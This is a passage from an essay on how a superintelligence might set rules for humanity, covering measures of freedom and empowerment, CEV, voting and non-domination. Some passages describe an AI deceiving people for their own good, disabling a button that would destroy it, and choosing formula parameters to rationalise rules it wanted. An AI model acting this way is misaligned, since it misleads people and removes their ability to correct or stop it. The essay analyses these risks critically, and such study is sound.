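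Pattanaik and Xu offered their own remedy in 2000, which Ryan (2012) summarises in *Freedom of Opportunity*. We start with a list of which options are similar, sort the options into as few groups of similar ones as possible, and count the groups. The three lifespans close to 80 years then make one group, while lifespans of 80 and 800 years make two.

If we measure freedom by counting groups of similar options, the answer depends on the list of which options count as similar. Suppose one set of rules offers lifespans of 80, 90, 100 and 110 years, and another offers 80, 400 and 800. If lifespans less than five years apart count as similar, the first set has four groups and the second has three. If lifespans less than fifty years apart count as similar, the first has one group and the second still has three. Pattanaik and Xu take the list as given. For options that don't lie on a scale, even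 drawing up the list would be controversial, since a believer may see two religions as completely different while an atheist can hardly tell them apart.

Another approach is to measure freedom by the range of options. According to Ryan, Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice* (1993) considers rankings in which a new option extends the range only if it lies outside the span of the existing ones. If someone could already live for either 80 or 800 years, the option of living for 440 would not extend the range, although many people might like it best.

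When people can pick any point on a scale, they have infinitely many options, so we can't compare their freedom by counting options. Barberà and colleagues mention that we can compare the sizes of the sets of options instead. But those sizes depend on whether we measure lifespans in years or by the speed of ageing, just as the odds did when the superintelligence drew a lifespan at random.

### Empowerment

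AI researchers developed a related measure for a different purpose. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment in 2005 as the greatest amount of information that its actions can carry about its future states. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, write it as the maximum mutual information between actions and states. If *A* is the action and *S* is the state that follows,

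empowerment = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)].

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about where the agent will end up, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what it did. The maximum is over how often the agent takes each action.

A traveller stands at a crossroads where four roads lead to four different towns. If she is equally likely to take any road, there are two bits of uncertainty about where she will be tonight. Knowing which road she took removes that uncertainty, so she has two bits of empowerment. If two of the roads lead to the same town, she can reach only three towns, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

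Now suppose there are only two roads, and floods send one traveller in ten to the wrong town. Before she sets off, there is one bit of uncertainty about which town she will reach. Once we know her road, 0.47 bits remain, so she has 0.53 bits of empowerment. If the floods sent half of all travellers to the wrong town, knowing her road would not help us predict her town, and she would have no empowerment.

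When every action reliably leads to a different state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states, so it ranks option sets as counting does. It also has the same problem with lifespans. If a model records lifespans to the day, a choice among three near-identical ones is worth 1.58 bits, while a choice between 80 and 800 years is worth one bit. If the model records only whole years, the three lifespans become a single state, and the choice among them is worth zero bits.

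Empowerment also depends on how far ahead we look. Suppose one crossroads leads to four towns, all dead ends, and another leads to two towns, each of which leads to four more. The first crossroads gives a traveller more empowerment over one day (two bits against one), but the second gives more over two days (three bits against two), because the traveller could then be in any of eight towns.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant. The assistant fills in text that a language model can easily predict and stops when the text becomes less predictable, so that programmers can spend their time on design decisions. It doesn't try to infer what they want. Its designers have to choose how predictable text must be for the assistant to write it, and assume that people don't mind leaving the predictable parts to it.

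### Human power as an AI's goal

Klyubin and colleagues' definition of empowerment ignores what people might be trying to achieve. Heitzig and Potham propose a measure based on goals, which they developed further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They want an AI to increase human power without trying to learn what any particular person wants, because people's goals change and are hard to identify. Their measure instead covers a wide range of goals that someone might have, and estimates how likely she would be to reach each one if she pursued it.

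If *C*(*g*) is her chance of reaching goal *g*, reduced to allow for delay, her power in bits is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ.

Someone who is sure to reach whichever of *k* goals she chooses scores log₂ *k* bits, the same as under empowerment. The number ζ (zeta) is greater than one, which gives extra weight to goals she can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to two. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses is worth zero bits, even though it could lead to any of four outcomes.

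Some of the behaviour Heitzig and Potham expect from such an AI would suit Yudkowsky's proposal. It would bind itself to announced policies when it could, because people reach their goals more often if they know how it will respond. It would also offer people few options, because they make more mistakes when they have many. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number is about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably someone picks the option that serves her goal.

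For someone with a β of three, the formula gives 19 options when ζ is two, and she would get what she wants only about half the time. Raising ζ to three would leave her nine or ten options, and she would get what she wants about 70 percent of the time. Heitzig and Potham prefer two because it has convenient formal properties, but that is a weak reason for someone who would rather have fewer options to accept it.

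They also expect the AI to do things that people might not welcome. It might give people false beliefs about each other when the truth would make them less able to reach their goals. For example, it might tell each village on a lake that the others were fishing lightly, so that none of them rushed to catch what was left. It would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently take away the power that its help gave people.

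### What the designer still has to decide

Heitzig and Potham derive most of their formulas from axioms, but they leave several numbers open and call them normative parameters. One is the rate at which the AI discounts future human power. At 1 percent a year, power in four hundred years counts for about 2 percent of what it counts for now. At 0.1 percent a year, it counts for 67 percent. A rule that gave people now alive more choices but let landowners keep their estates for centuries might look good at the higher rate but not at the lower one.

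Another parameter concerns how to combine the power of different people. An AI that helps one person can leave someone else with fewer options, the problem that gives *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) its title. Heitzig and Potham combine individual power as

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum is over people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the AI protects those with little power. Suppose one rule would give Ann and Ben two options each, while another would give Ann four and Ben one. The table compares their method, with ξ set to one, with two simpler methods.

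| Rule | Total number of options | Total bits | Heitzig and Potham's *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has two options, Ben has two | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ann has four options, Ben has one | 5 | 2 | −0.32 |

Adding up options favours the unequal rule, adding up bits leads to a tie, and Heitzig and Potham's method favours the equal rule. They defend their strong aversion to inequality by appealing to minimal individual rights. The strength of that aversion depends on ξ. When ξ is one, no gain to a single other person with one bit of power can make up for taking away Ben's only choice. When ξ is three, no gain to seven such people can. To protect Ben's last bit against gains to everyone else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33.

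The same formula would give a superintelligence a reason to keep the population small if it could influence how many children people had. Each additional person adds to the sum, so *P* falls unless that person has unlimited power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population ethics and about who counts as human are likely to arise.

The designer also has to supply the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state of the world satisfies at least one of them. One of their axioms is that a person's power depends on how attainable her goals are, not on which goals they are. This resembles the no-choice axiom and has a similar effect. If the list includes living for 80 years, for 80 years and a day, and for 80 years and two days, those goals together count three times as much as living for 800 years. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing goals from what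 large language models have learned about people. That would spare the designer from writing the list by hand, but goals that few people have written about might be missing from it.

A rule-setter that uses a measure of freedom or power still has to make judgements, but the measure can make some of them easier to see. Someone who lost out under the rules could ask why ξ was one and not 33, and work out how the rules would have differed. Carolyn's customers couldn't do that if she told them only that her layout was good for them. A list of a million goals would be much harder to examine than the value of ξ. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals, or of how finely the model divides up the world, could produce a convenient but inaccurate picture.

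A superintelligence's foresight also makes the formula's parameters harder to trust. If each of the six parameters could take ten values, there would be a million combinations, or about 20 bits of choice. A superintelligence could work out which rules each combination would lead to. If it did this before setting the parameters, it could pick the rules it wanted and then present the formula as its reason for them.

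## Does it help if people choose or can change the rules themselves?

If a superintelligence could pick whichever formula for freedom gave it the rules it wanted, an obvious remedy is to let the people who will live under the rules choose them. Their choice would still favour some lives over others, but people might accept the rules anyway, just as the loser of a fair election can accept the result without believing that the voters were neutral about her.

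### What humanity would agree on

CEV is one way of letting people choose, although it derives the rules from their extrapolated wishes rather than from a vote. People who disagree about ageing might still accept CEV as a way to settle the question. Arbital compares them to two physicists whose figures for the mass of an electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, and a figure in between would satisfy neither. But both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence by the ordinary rules of probability, especially before it has given an answer.

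If people's wishes still conflicted after they had learned everything relevant, the result would depend on how the procedure combined them. Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority vote. In his first sketch, a weak, confused preference among 60 percent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one among 10 percent. Suppose that out of every 100 people, 60 favor a new rule and care one unit each, while 10 oppose it and care seven units each. The rule wins 60 to 10 if the procedure counts people, but loses 70 to 60 if it counts strength of feeling.

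Procedures can also contain flaws that their designers miss. A note from 2023 in Arbital's article credits Thomas Cederborg with finding one in a proposal of Nick Bostrom's, in which delegates bargain over what to do and, if they can't agree, a lottery picks one of them to decide everything. Suppose 99 percent of delegates would create a heaven worth +1 to everybody, while 1 percent would create a hell worth −100 to everybody else. To an ordinary delegate, the lottery is worth

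0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1 percent can therefore demand all the resources in exchange for not creating hell. Giving every delegate the same chance looks fair, but here it hands the future to the worst of them.

Yudkowsky admitted that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision, but he thought the programmers could at least avoid choosing for their own benefit. He imagined members of al-Qaeda writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanting to avoid a terrible mistake. He would advise them to consult the whole world rather than trust their present beliefs, so he concluded that he should do the same. He also said he would delete your name from any advice you gave him before he read it, so you couldn't tell him to put you in charge.

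This excludes the crudest favouritism, but it leaves open whether to count everyone equally or give more weight to stronger feelings. Someone with unusually strong feelings could recommend giving them more weight without naming herself, knowing that it would help her.

### Everyone together or each person separately

A superintelligence could instead let each person's extrapolated wishes govern only her own life. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a good place to end up but a bad place to start, and calls it a "one-way hatch". If humanity starts with a collective procedure, it can later give everyone separate control. But if it starts with separate control, no one has the authority to change the terms on which individuals deal with each other, so any mistake the programmers made in those terms would last forever.

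It would be almost impossible for separate individuals to agree to change the terms if each of them had a veto. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refused would be about e⁻⁸, or 0.03 percent.

Separate control also requires someone to decide who counts as an individual. Yudkowsky argues that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, since that plan comes from its genes and its parents. A machine that served only the infant's own wishes might help it develop into something that isn't human. He would rather let humanity decide such cases, and whether chimpanzees should have a say.

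One of his correspondents, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable with this because CEV might take away the vote of 20 percent of extrapolated humanity if the other 80 percent wanted it to. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real possibility. He asked Rovner whether a minority's belief in an inalienable right should have power over him. Rovner answered that it should have power only over the minority themselves, and Yudkowsky pointed out that this was already the individual procedure. When Rovner said that libertarians don't impose their will on others, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

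He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion. He wasn't sure it was correct, and he preferred the starting point that people could leave. He also refused to include a bill of rights, because he thought that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong.

His reply to Rovner treats two impositions as equal when they aren't. Someone who has to live under libertarian rules loses power over other people, but someone the majority disenfranchises may lose power over her own life. She may also be unable to get out of collective rule, since a minority that has lost its vote can't vote to get it back.

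Yudkowsky's safeguard is a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted result and could switch the machine off but not adjust it. He also recognized that a judge who rejected whatever shocked her could block a future because of the prejudices of her own time. People from 1800, for example, would be horrified by much of the America of 2000, and even many abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people.

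### Rules that people would have chosen

Even if CEV worked perfectly, nobody would have chosen its rules in the ordinary sense. In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to a similar argument in political philosophy, that principles are justified if people would have agreed to them in suitable circumstances. He argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable, but that doesn't entitle a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

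Dworkin would have sold the painting because he didn't know its value, whereas coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is based on what people would want if they knew more. But even if a dealer knew that Dworkin would be happier with the money and would agree after a year's reflection, the dealer still couldn't take the painting and leave the money without his consent.

Hypothetical consent seems to count for more when the person can't be asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious woman because she would want it, and this respects her wishes as far as he can. Once she wakes up, he has to ask before operating again. If she refuses because she misunderstands the risks, he can explain them, but he can't operate on the grounds that she would agree if she understood them.

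Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should accept his refusal, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which might not have those faults. But there is also a reason to accept Fred's refusal that doesn't depend on the risk of error. It is his life, and he may want to make the decision himself even if someone else would make it better.

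How much this matters depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance, the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to the person who is supposed to have it. The unconscious patient would probably agree at once. At the other extreme, her extrapolated self might want something she would find incomprehensible. His example is distant future selves who value cheesecake enormously for no reason anyone can now understand. He wouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake for their sake, though he might stop people from destroying it. A superintelligence that ended a plague would be close to the surgeon's position, while one that changed the rules of inheritance for reasons nobody alive could follow would be much further from it.

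CEV does give people some influence, since the rules would have been different if they had cared about different things. In the earlier example of the AI that tops up people's earnings, the rule also depended on what people were like, but that didn't reassure the sceptic because she wanted the result to depend on something she did.

### Holding a vote

Most people can say which rules they want, so a superintelligence could ask them. It would then face a version of Carolyn's problem, because it would have to decide which options to put on the ballot, in what order, and how to describe them, and those decisions would affect how people voted.

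The order alone can settle the result. Suppose voters fall into three equal groups, which rank three rules about ageing as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep ageing as it is | Make ageing optional | End ageing for everyone |
| B | Make ageing optional | End ageing for everyone | Keep ageing as it is |
| C | End ageing for everyone | Keep ageing as it is | Make ageing optional |

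Majority preferences can form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. For example, two-thirds of voters might prefer keeping ageing to making it optional, two-thirds might prefer making it optional to ending it, and two-thirds might prefer ending it to keeping it. If people vote on two of these rules and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins. A superintelligence that knew how people would vote could therefore choose the rule by choosing the order of the votes.

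This power disappears when most people prefer one rule to each of the others, because that rule wins whatever the order of the votes. Voting is therefore most useful where people largely agree, and so is CEV. In a small-scale example from 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. The organisers kept the principles that different groups of voters supported. They left out one proposal that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about both. Yudkowsky and Rovner were divided over the same question, and leaving it out of the principles doesn't settle what the chatbot should do when individual liberty and the common good conflict.

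### Reasons that favour nobody's way of life

If no procedure is neutral in its results, the reasons for the rules might still be neutral. The American philosopher John Rawls defended a form of this idea, called neutrality of justification, in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought neutrality of effect was impossible, since any lasting constitution influences which ways of life attract followers. But he also thought that a constitution shouldn't rest on one religion or one view of what makes a life worthwhile, and that citizens should justify it to each other with reasons that people of different faiths could reasonably accept.

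A superintelligence could defend equal inheritance on the grounds that all children need something to live on, whatever they decide to do, but not on the grounds that farming is the noblest occupation and equal shares keep more people on the land. Rawls listed "primary goods", such as income, liberties and opportunities, which he thought people would want whatever else they wanted. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that these goods are more useful for some lives than for others. Someone who wants to get ahead on her own can use a high income better than someone whose ideal life depends on a close community with shared values.

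People may disagree even about health, which seems less contentious. A religious community might treat old age as a preparation for death and think that its members need it. If a superintelligence abolished ageing because everybody needs a healthy body, that reason would contradict the community's view of what a body is for. Making ageing optional would be easier to defend to its members, though they might still see their children choose not to age.

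Neutral reasons also leave many details of a rule undecided. For example, optional ageing might or might not preserve women's fertility, and the superintelligence could justify either version by saying that people should be able to stay healthy for as long as they like. If it secretly wanted a smaller population, it could pick the version that doesn't preserve fertility without saying anything false about why it made ageing optional. So it would have to justify its choice of version as well as the decision to make ageing optional.

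Joseph Raz thought governments shouldn't aim at this sort of neutrality. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he points out that two people can't practise monogamous marriage by themselves, because it needs a culture that recognises it. If a government refuses to support such worthwhile practices, some may die out, and people will lose options they would have valued. Raz concludes that governments should help to keep good options available.

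Raz is right that rules justified by neutral reasons can leave people worse off. If nobody aged, lifelong marriage might become rare, even though no one had argued against it. But to follow Raz, a superintelligence would have to judge which human practices deserved to survive, and people might not be able to replace it if it judged badly, as voters can replace a government.

### Defending the rules in public

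Rawls also held that people should be able to know the principles behind their institutions. Thaler and Sunstein borrowed this idea for nudges, saying a government shouldn't adopt a policy it couldn't or wouldn't defend openly to its citizens. Ivanković and Moles allow that the reasons for an arrangement may have to be accessible or acceptable to the people it affects. People can have access to a reason without finding it acceptable. The landowner's daughter in the earlier example might understand perfectly why a new law disinherits her and still have good grounds to reject it.

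Publicity requires more than a general announcement. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, quotes Thaler and Sunstein on a government that announces it will use subliminal advertising against violent crime. They don't think disclosure is enough, because nobody could monitor the messages. Others have demanded that people notice every nudge as it happens. Schmidt finds this excessive, since somebody will always be absent-minded. He asks that a watchful person be able to detect each nudge and understand its purpose with reasonable effort. He points out that we expect no more of other policies. Few drivers, for example, know the safety regulations that shaped their car, but they can find out.

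Some worry that nudges will stop working if people are told about them. Schmidt cites early evidence that they mostly keep working, and he would accept some loss of effect in exchange for openness. Background rules don't have this problem. If bodies stopped declining at twenty-five, for example, people who knew why would stay just as healthy.

A superintelligence has less excuse for secrecy than a government that uses nudges. Yudkowsky wanted coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) not to explain its reasoning. This would fail the publicity test, though it would protect people from a machine that was too persuasive.

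That danger also points to a weakness in the test. A government that has to defend its policies in public can lose the argument, but a superintelligence might be able to make a convincing case for any rule it liked, so its success in debate would prove little. Requiring it to publish the alternatives it had rejected, with its predictions for each, would be more useful. People could then see that it had considered an ageing rule that preserved fertility, and ask why it had rejected that rule.

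### Many communities and a right to leave

People who can't agree on one set of rules might not need to. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He proposes a "framework for utopia", in which people can start whatever communities they like and nobody has to stay in one. A community may be as strict as its members wish, even though the framework itself is libertarian.

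The blogger Scott Alexander developed a similar idea in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines empty islands where any group can start its own society, under a central government that keeps the peace and protects everybody's right to leave. A superintelligence could go further than either writer proposed and give each island its own rule for ageing, so that people who wanted to grow old could live among others who did too.

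This would spare people many conflicts, but the framework has rules of its own, which apply to everybody. Some of them would be as contentious as any rule about ageing:

- **Children.** They don't choose where they are born. Nozick thought that they should somehow learn about the alternatives, and saw that a strict community might want to keep exactly that knowledge from them. Alexander's central government insists that they find out. A community whose way of life depends on isolation would lose that dispute.
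- **Leaving.** A man of 300 who moved from an island without ageing to one where people live for eighty years might die on arrival. His right to leave would be worth little unless the framework specified what happened to his body. It would also need to say whether he could take a share of his community's property, and whether anyone had to let him in.
- **Resources.** Suppose two communities start with a million people each, and one grows by 2 percent a year while the other stays the same size. After 350 years the first is about a thousand times larger. If the framework divides land equally between people, the smaller community keeps about a thousandth of it. If it divides land equally between communities, each member of the larger one has about a thousandth as much as each member of the smaller.
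- **Membership.** Yudkowsky worried about a world in which people could do anything they liked with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. The victims would need protection from their own community, and someone would have to decide which beings qualified.

The framework would make the choice of rules matter less to adults who could afford to move. But if the framework was a mistake, it would be hard to escape, for the reason Yudkowsky gave against starting with separate individuals. Each community would have reason to keep its independence, and perhaps nobody would have the authority to change the terms between them.

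### A kind master

All these proposals concern how the rules come about. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which Schmidt relies on, is about who holds power afterwards. For Pettit, people are unfree as soon as they live under what Schmidt calls alien control. A horse isn't free just because its rider lets it wander where it likes, since the rider can still pull the reins at any moment. Pettit calls freedom from such power non-domination.

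In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this to a superintelligence that wishes people well. He compares people living under it to pets, which can run around only as long as their owner lets them, however kind the owner is. He argues that a government's power is compatible with freedom when citizens can challenge its decisions and ultimately overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence clever enough to stop them. Designing it never to want to harm people wouldn't help much, in Sparrow's view, because it could still harm them if it did want to. Permanently fixing its motives would also be dangerous, since its idea of human interests might be wrong. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to such a machine.

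Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would make it bad for God to exist, which many people who accept Pettit's view of freedom may not want to say. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denies that we should want as much freedom as possible. In Luck's example, luxury corrupts humanity, which then decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. A machine that could never act against human interests would have to allow this, and Luck would prefer one that stopped it.

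The example shows that domination can be worth accepting to protect others from us. It is less persuasive for rules about ageing or inheritance, which mainly affect the people who live under them. Luck also isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

A superintelligence that set the rules and then vanished, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, would dominate nobody after it left, because domination requires an agent. But people might then be unable to fix a rule that turned out badly. If the superintelligence stayed, it could fix the rule, but people would depend on its willingness to do so.

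### Keeping control

Schmidt looks for a way to keep the helper without being dominated by it. In an example he takes from Pettit, someone who wants to eat less sugar gives her partner the key to her sweet cabinet, on condition that she can have it back at a day's notice. Her partner can keep her from her sweets, but he doesn't dominate her, because she controls his power to do so. If she had handed over the key for good, she would have consented to his power and then lost control of it. A single referendum that let a superintelligence decide everything from then on would be the same kind of consent.

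For governments, Schmidt thinks the remedy is democratic control. People need an equal share of influence over what the government does, and that influence has to push policy in a direction they want. Elections aren't enough for this, so he adds courts, regulators and campaign groups that watch particular policies and challenge them on behalf of people who don't have time to do so.

Democratic control doesn't require everyone to agree. In February 2018 the Dutch upper house voted 38 to 36 to register citizens as organ donors unless they opt out, according to LSE's *The power to nudge* (2018). The losing side could campaign to repeal the law, and any citizen who disliked it could opt out in the meantime. People who disliked a new law of nature could campaign to repeal it but couldn't opt out, and the repeal would take effect only if the superintelligence complied.

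Schmidt's remedy is hardest to transfer here. A government that ignores a court needs soldiers and officials who will ignore the court too. People would control a superintelligence only as long as it obeyed them or they had a way to stop it that it couldn't remove. Companies already try to build this kind of obedience into much weaker systems. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model not to undermine human oversight, and it gives the company's official processes the final say when instructions about safety conflict. This lets humans keep the power to correct the model, but most of the people who will live with such systems have no vote in those processes.

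Steering people more can sometimes reduce domination if the steering is under democratic control. Schmidt argues that companies already nudge people constantly without telling them or answering to them, and that open public nudges could limit this. Similarly, a rule that broke up large estates could free tenants from landowners who control both their homes and their jobs. But if the superintelligence answered to no one, it would dominate the tenants in the landowners' place.

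### Rules that last and rules that people can change

The reason for having rules is that people can plan around them, and the power to change rules makes planning harder. Suppose someone makes a plan that depends on an inheritance law staying the same for fifty years. If the law has a 1 percent chance of changing each year, the probability that it lasts that long is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, the probability falls to about 8 percent.

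People can control a rule without constantly changing it. In Pettit's example, a rider who lets her horse choose the path remains in control as long as she could pull the reins if she wanted to. Schmidt calls this reserve control. Likewise, a rule could stay the same for centuries because people were content with it, and they would still be free in Pettit's sense if they could have changed it.

People could also protect plans by delaying changes. If a new inheritance law took effect fifty years after the vote, the thirty-year-old's plan would be safe, but the old law would keep harming people until then. Requiring a two-thirds majority would make changes rarer, but it would also let slightly more than a third of voters keep a bad rule in force. A compromise would be to let people suspend a harmful new rule quickly but introduce another rule only slowly. Yudkowsky suggested something similar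 when he wanted CEV to be cautious about saying "yes" and to listen carefully for "no".

He also wanted it to act before anyone complained. If people scream, he writes, the rules change, and "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". This would prevent a lot of suffering but make planning harder. A rule that everybody was happy with could disappear overnight because of what they would have thought of it thirty years later.

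Yudkowsky expected prediction to give way to direct voting once people knew enough for their decisions to match their deeper wishes. Parents similarly hand over control to their children. Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who thinks parents' power over children is justified but should involve as little domination as good care allows. In most countries the law ends that power at a fixed age, whether or not the parents think their child is ready. Under CEV, the superintelligence itself would calculate when humanity was ready. A fixed date would better protect people's freedom, but they might still be making terrible decisions when it came.

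Even a secure right to vote on the rules would be worth less to people born later. Thomas Jefferson suggested in a letter to James Madison in 1789 that every law should expire after nineteen years, because by then most of the adults alive when it passed would be dead, and the dead have no right to bind the living. The rule for ageing would change how long that takes. In a stable population where everyone lives to exactly 80 and votes from 21, half of today's voters are dead in about 30 years. If everyone lived to 800, it would take about 390 years, and until then the people who first approved the rules could outvote everyone born since.
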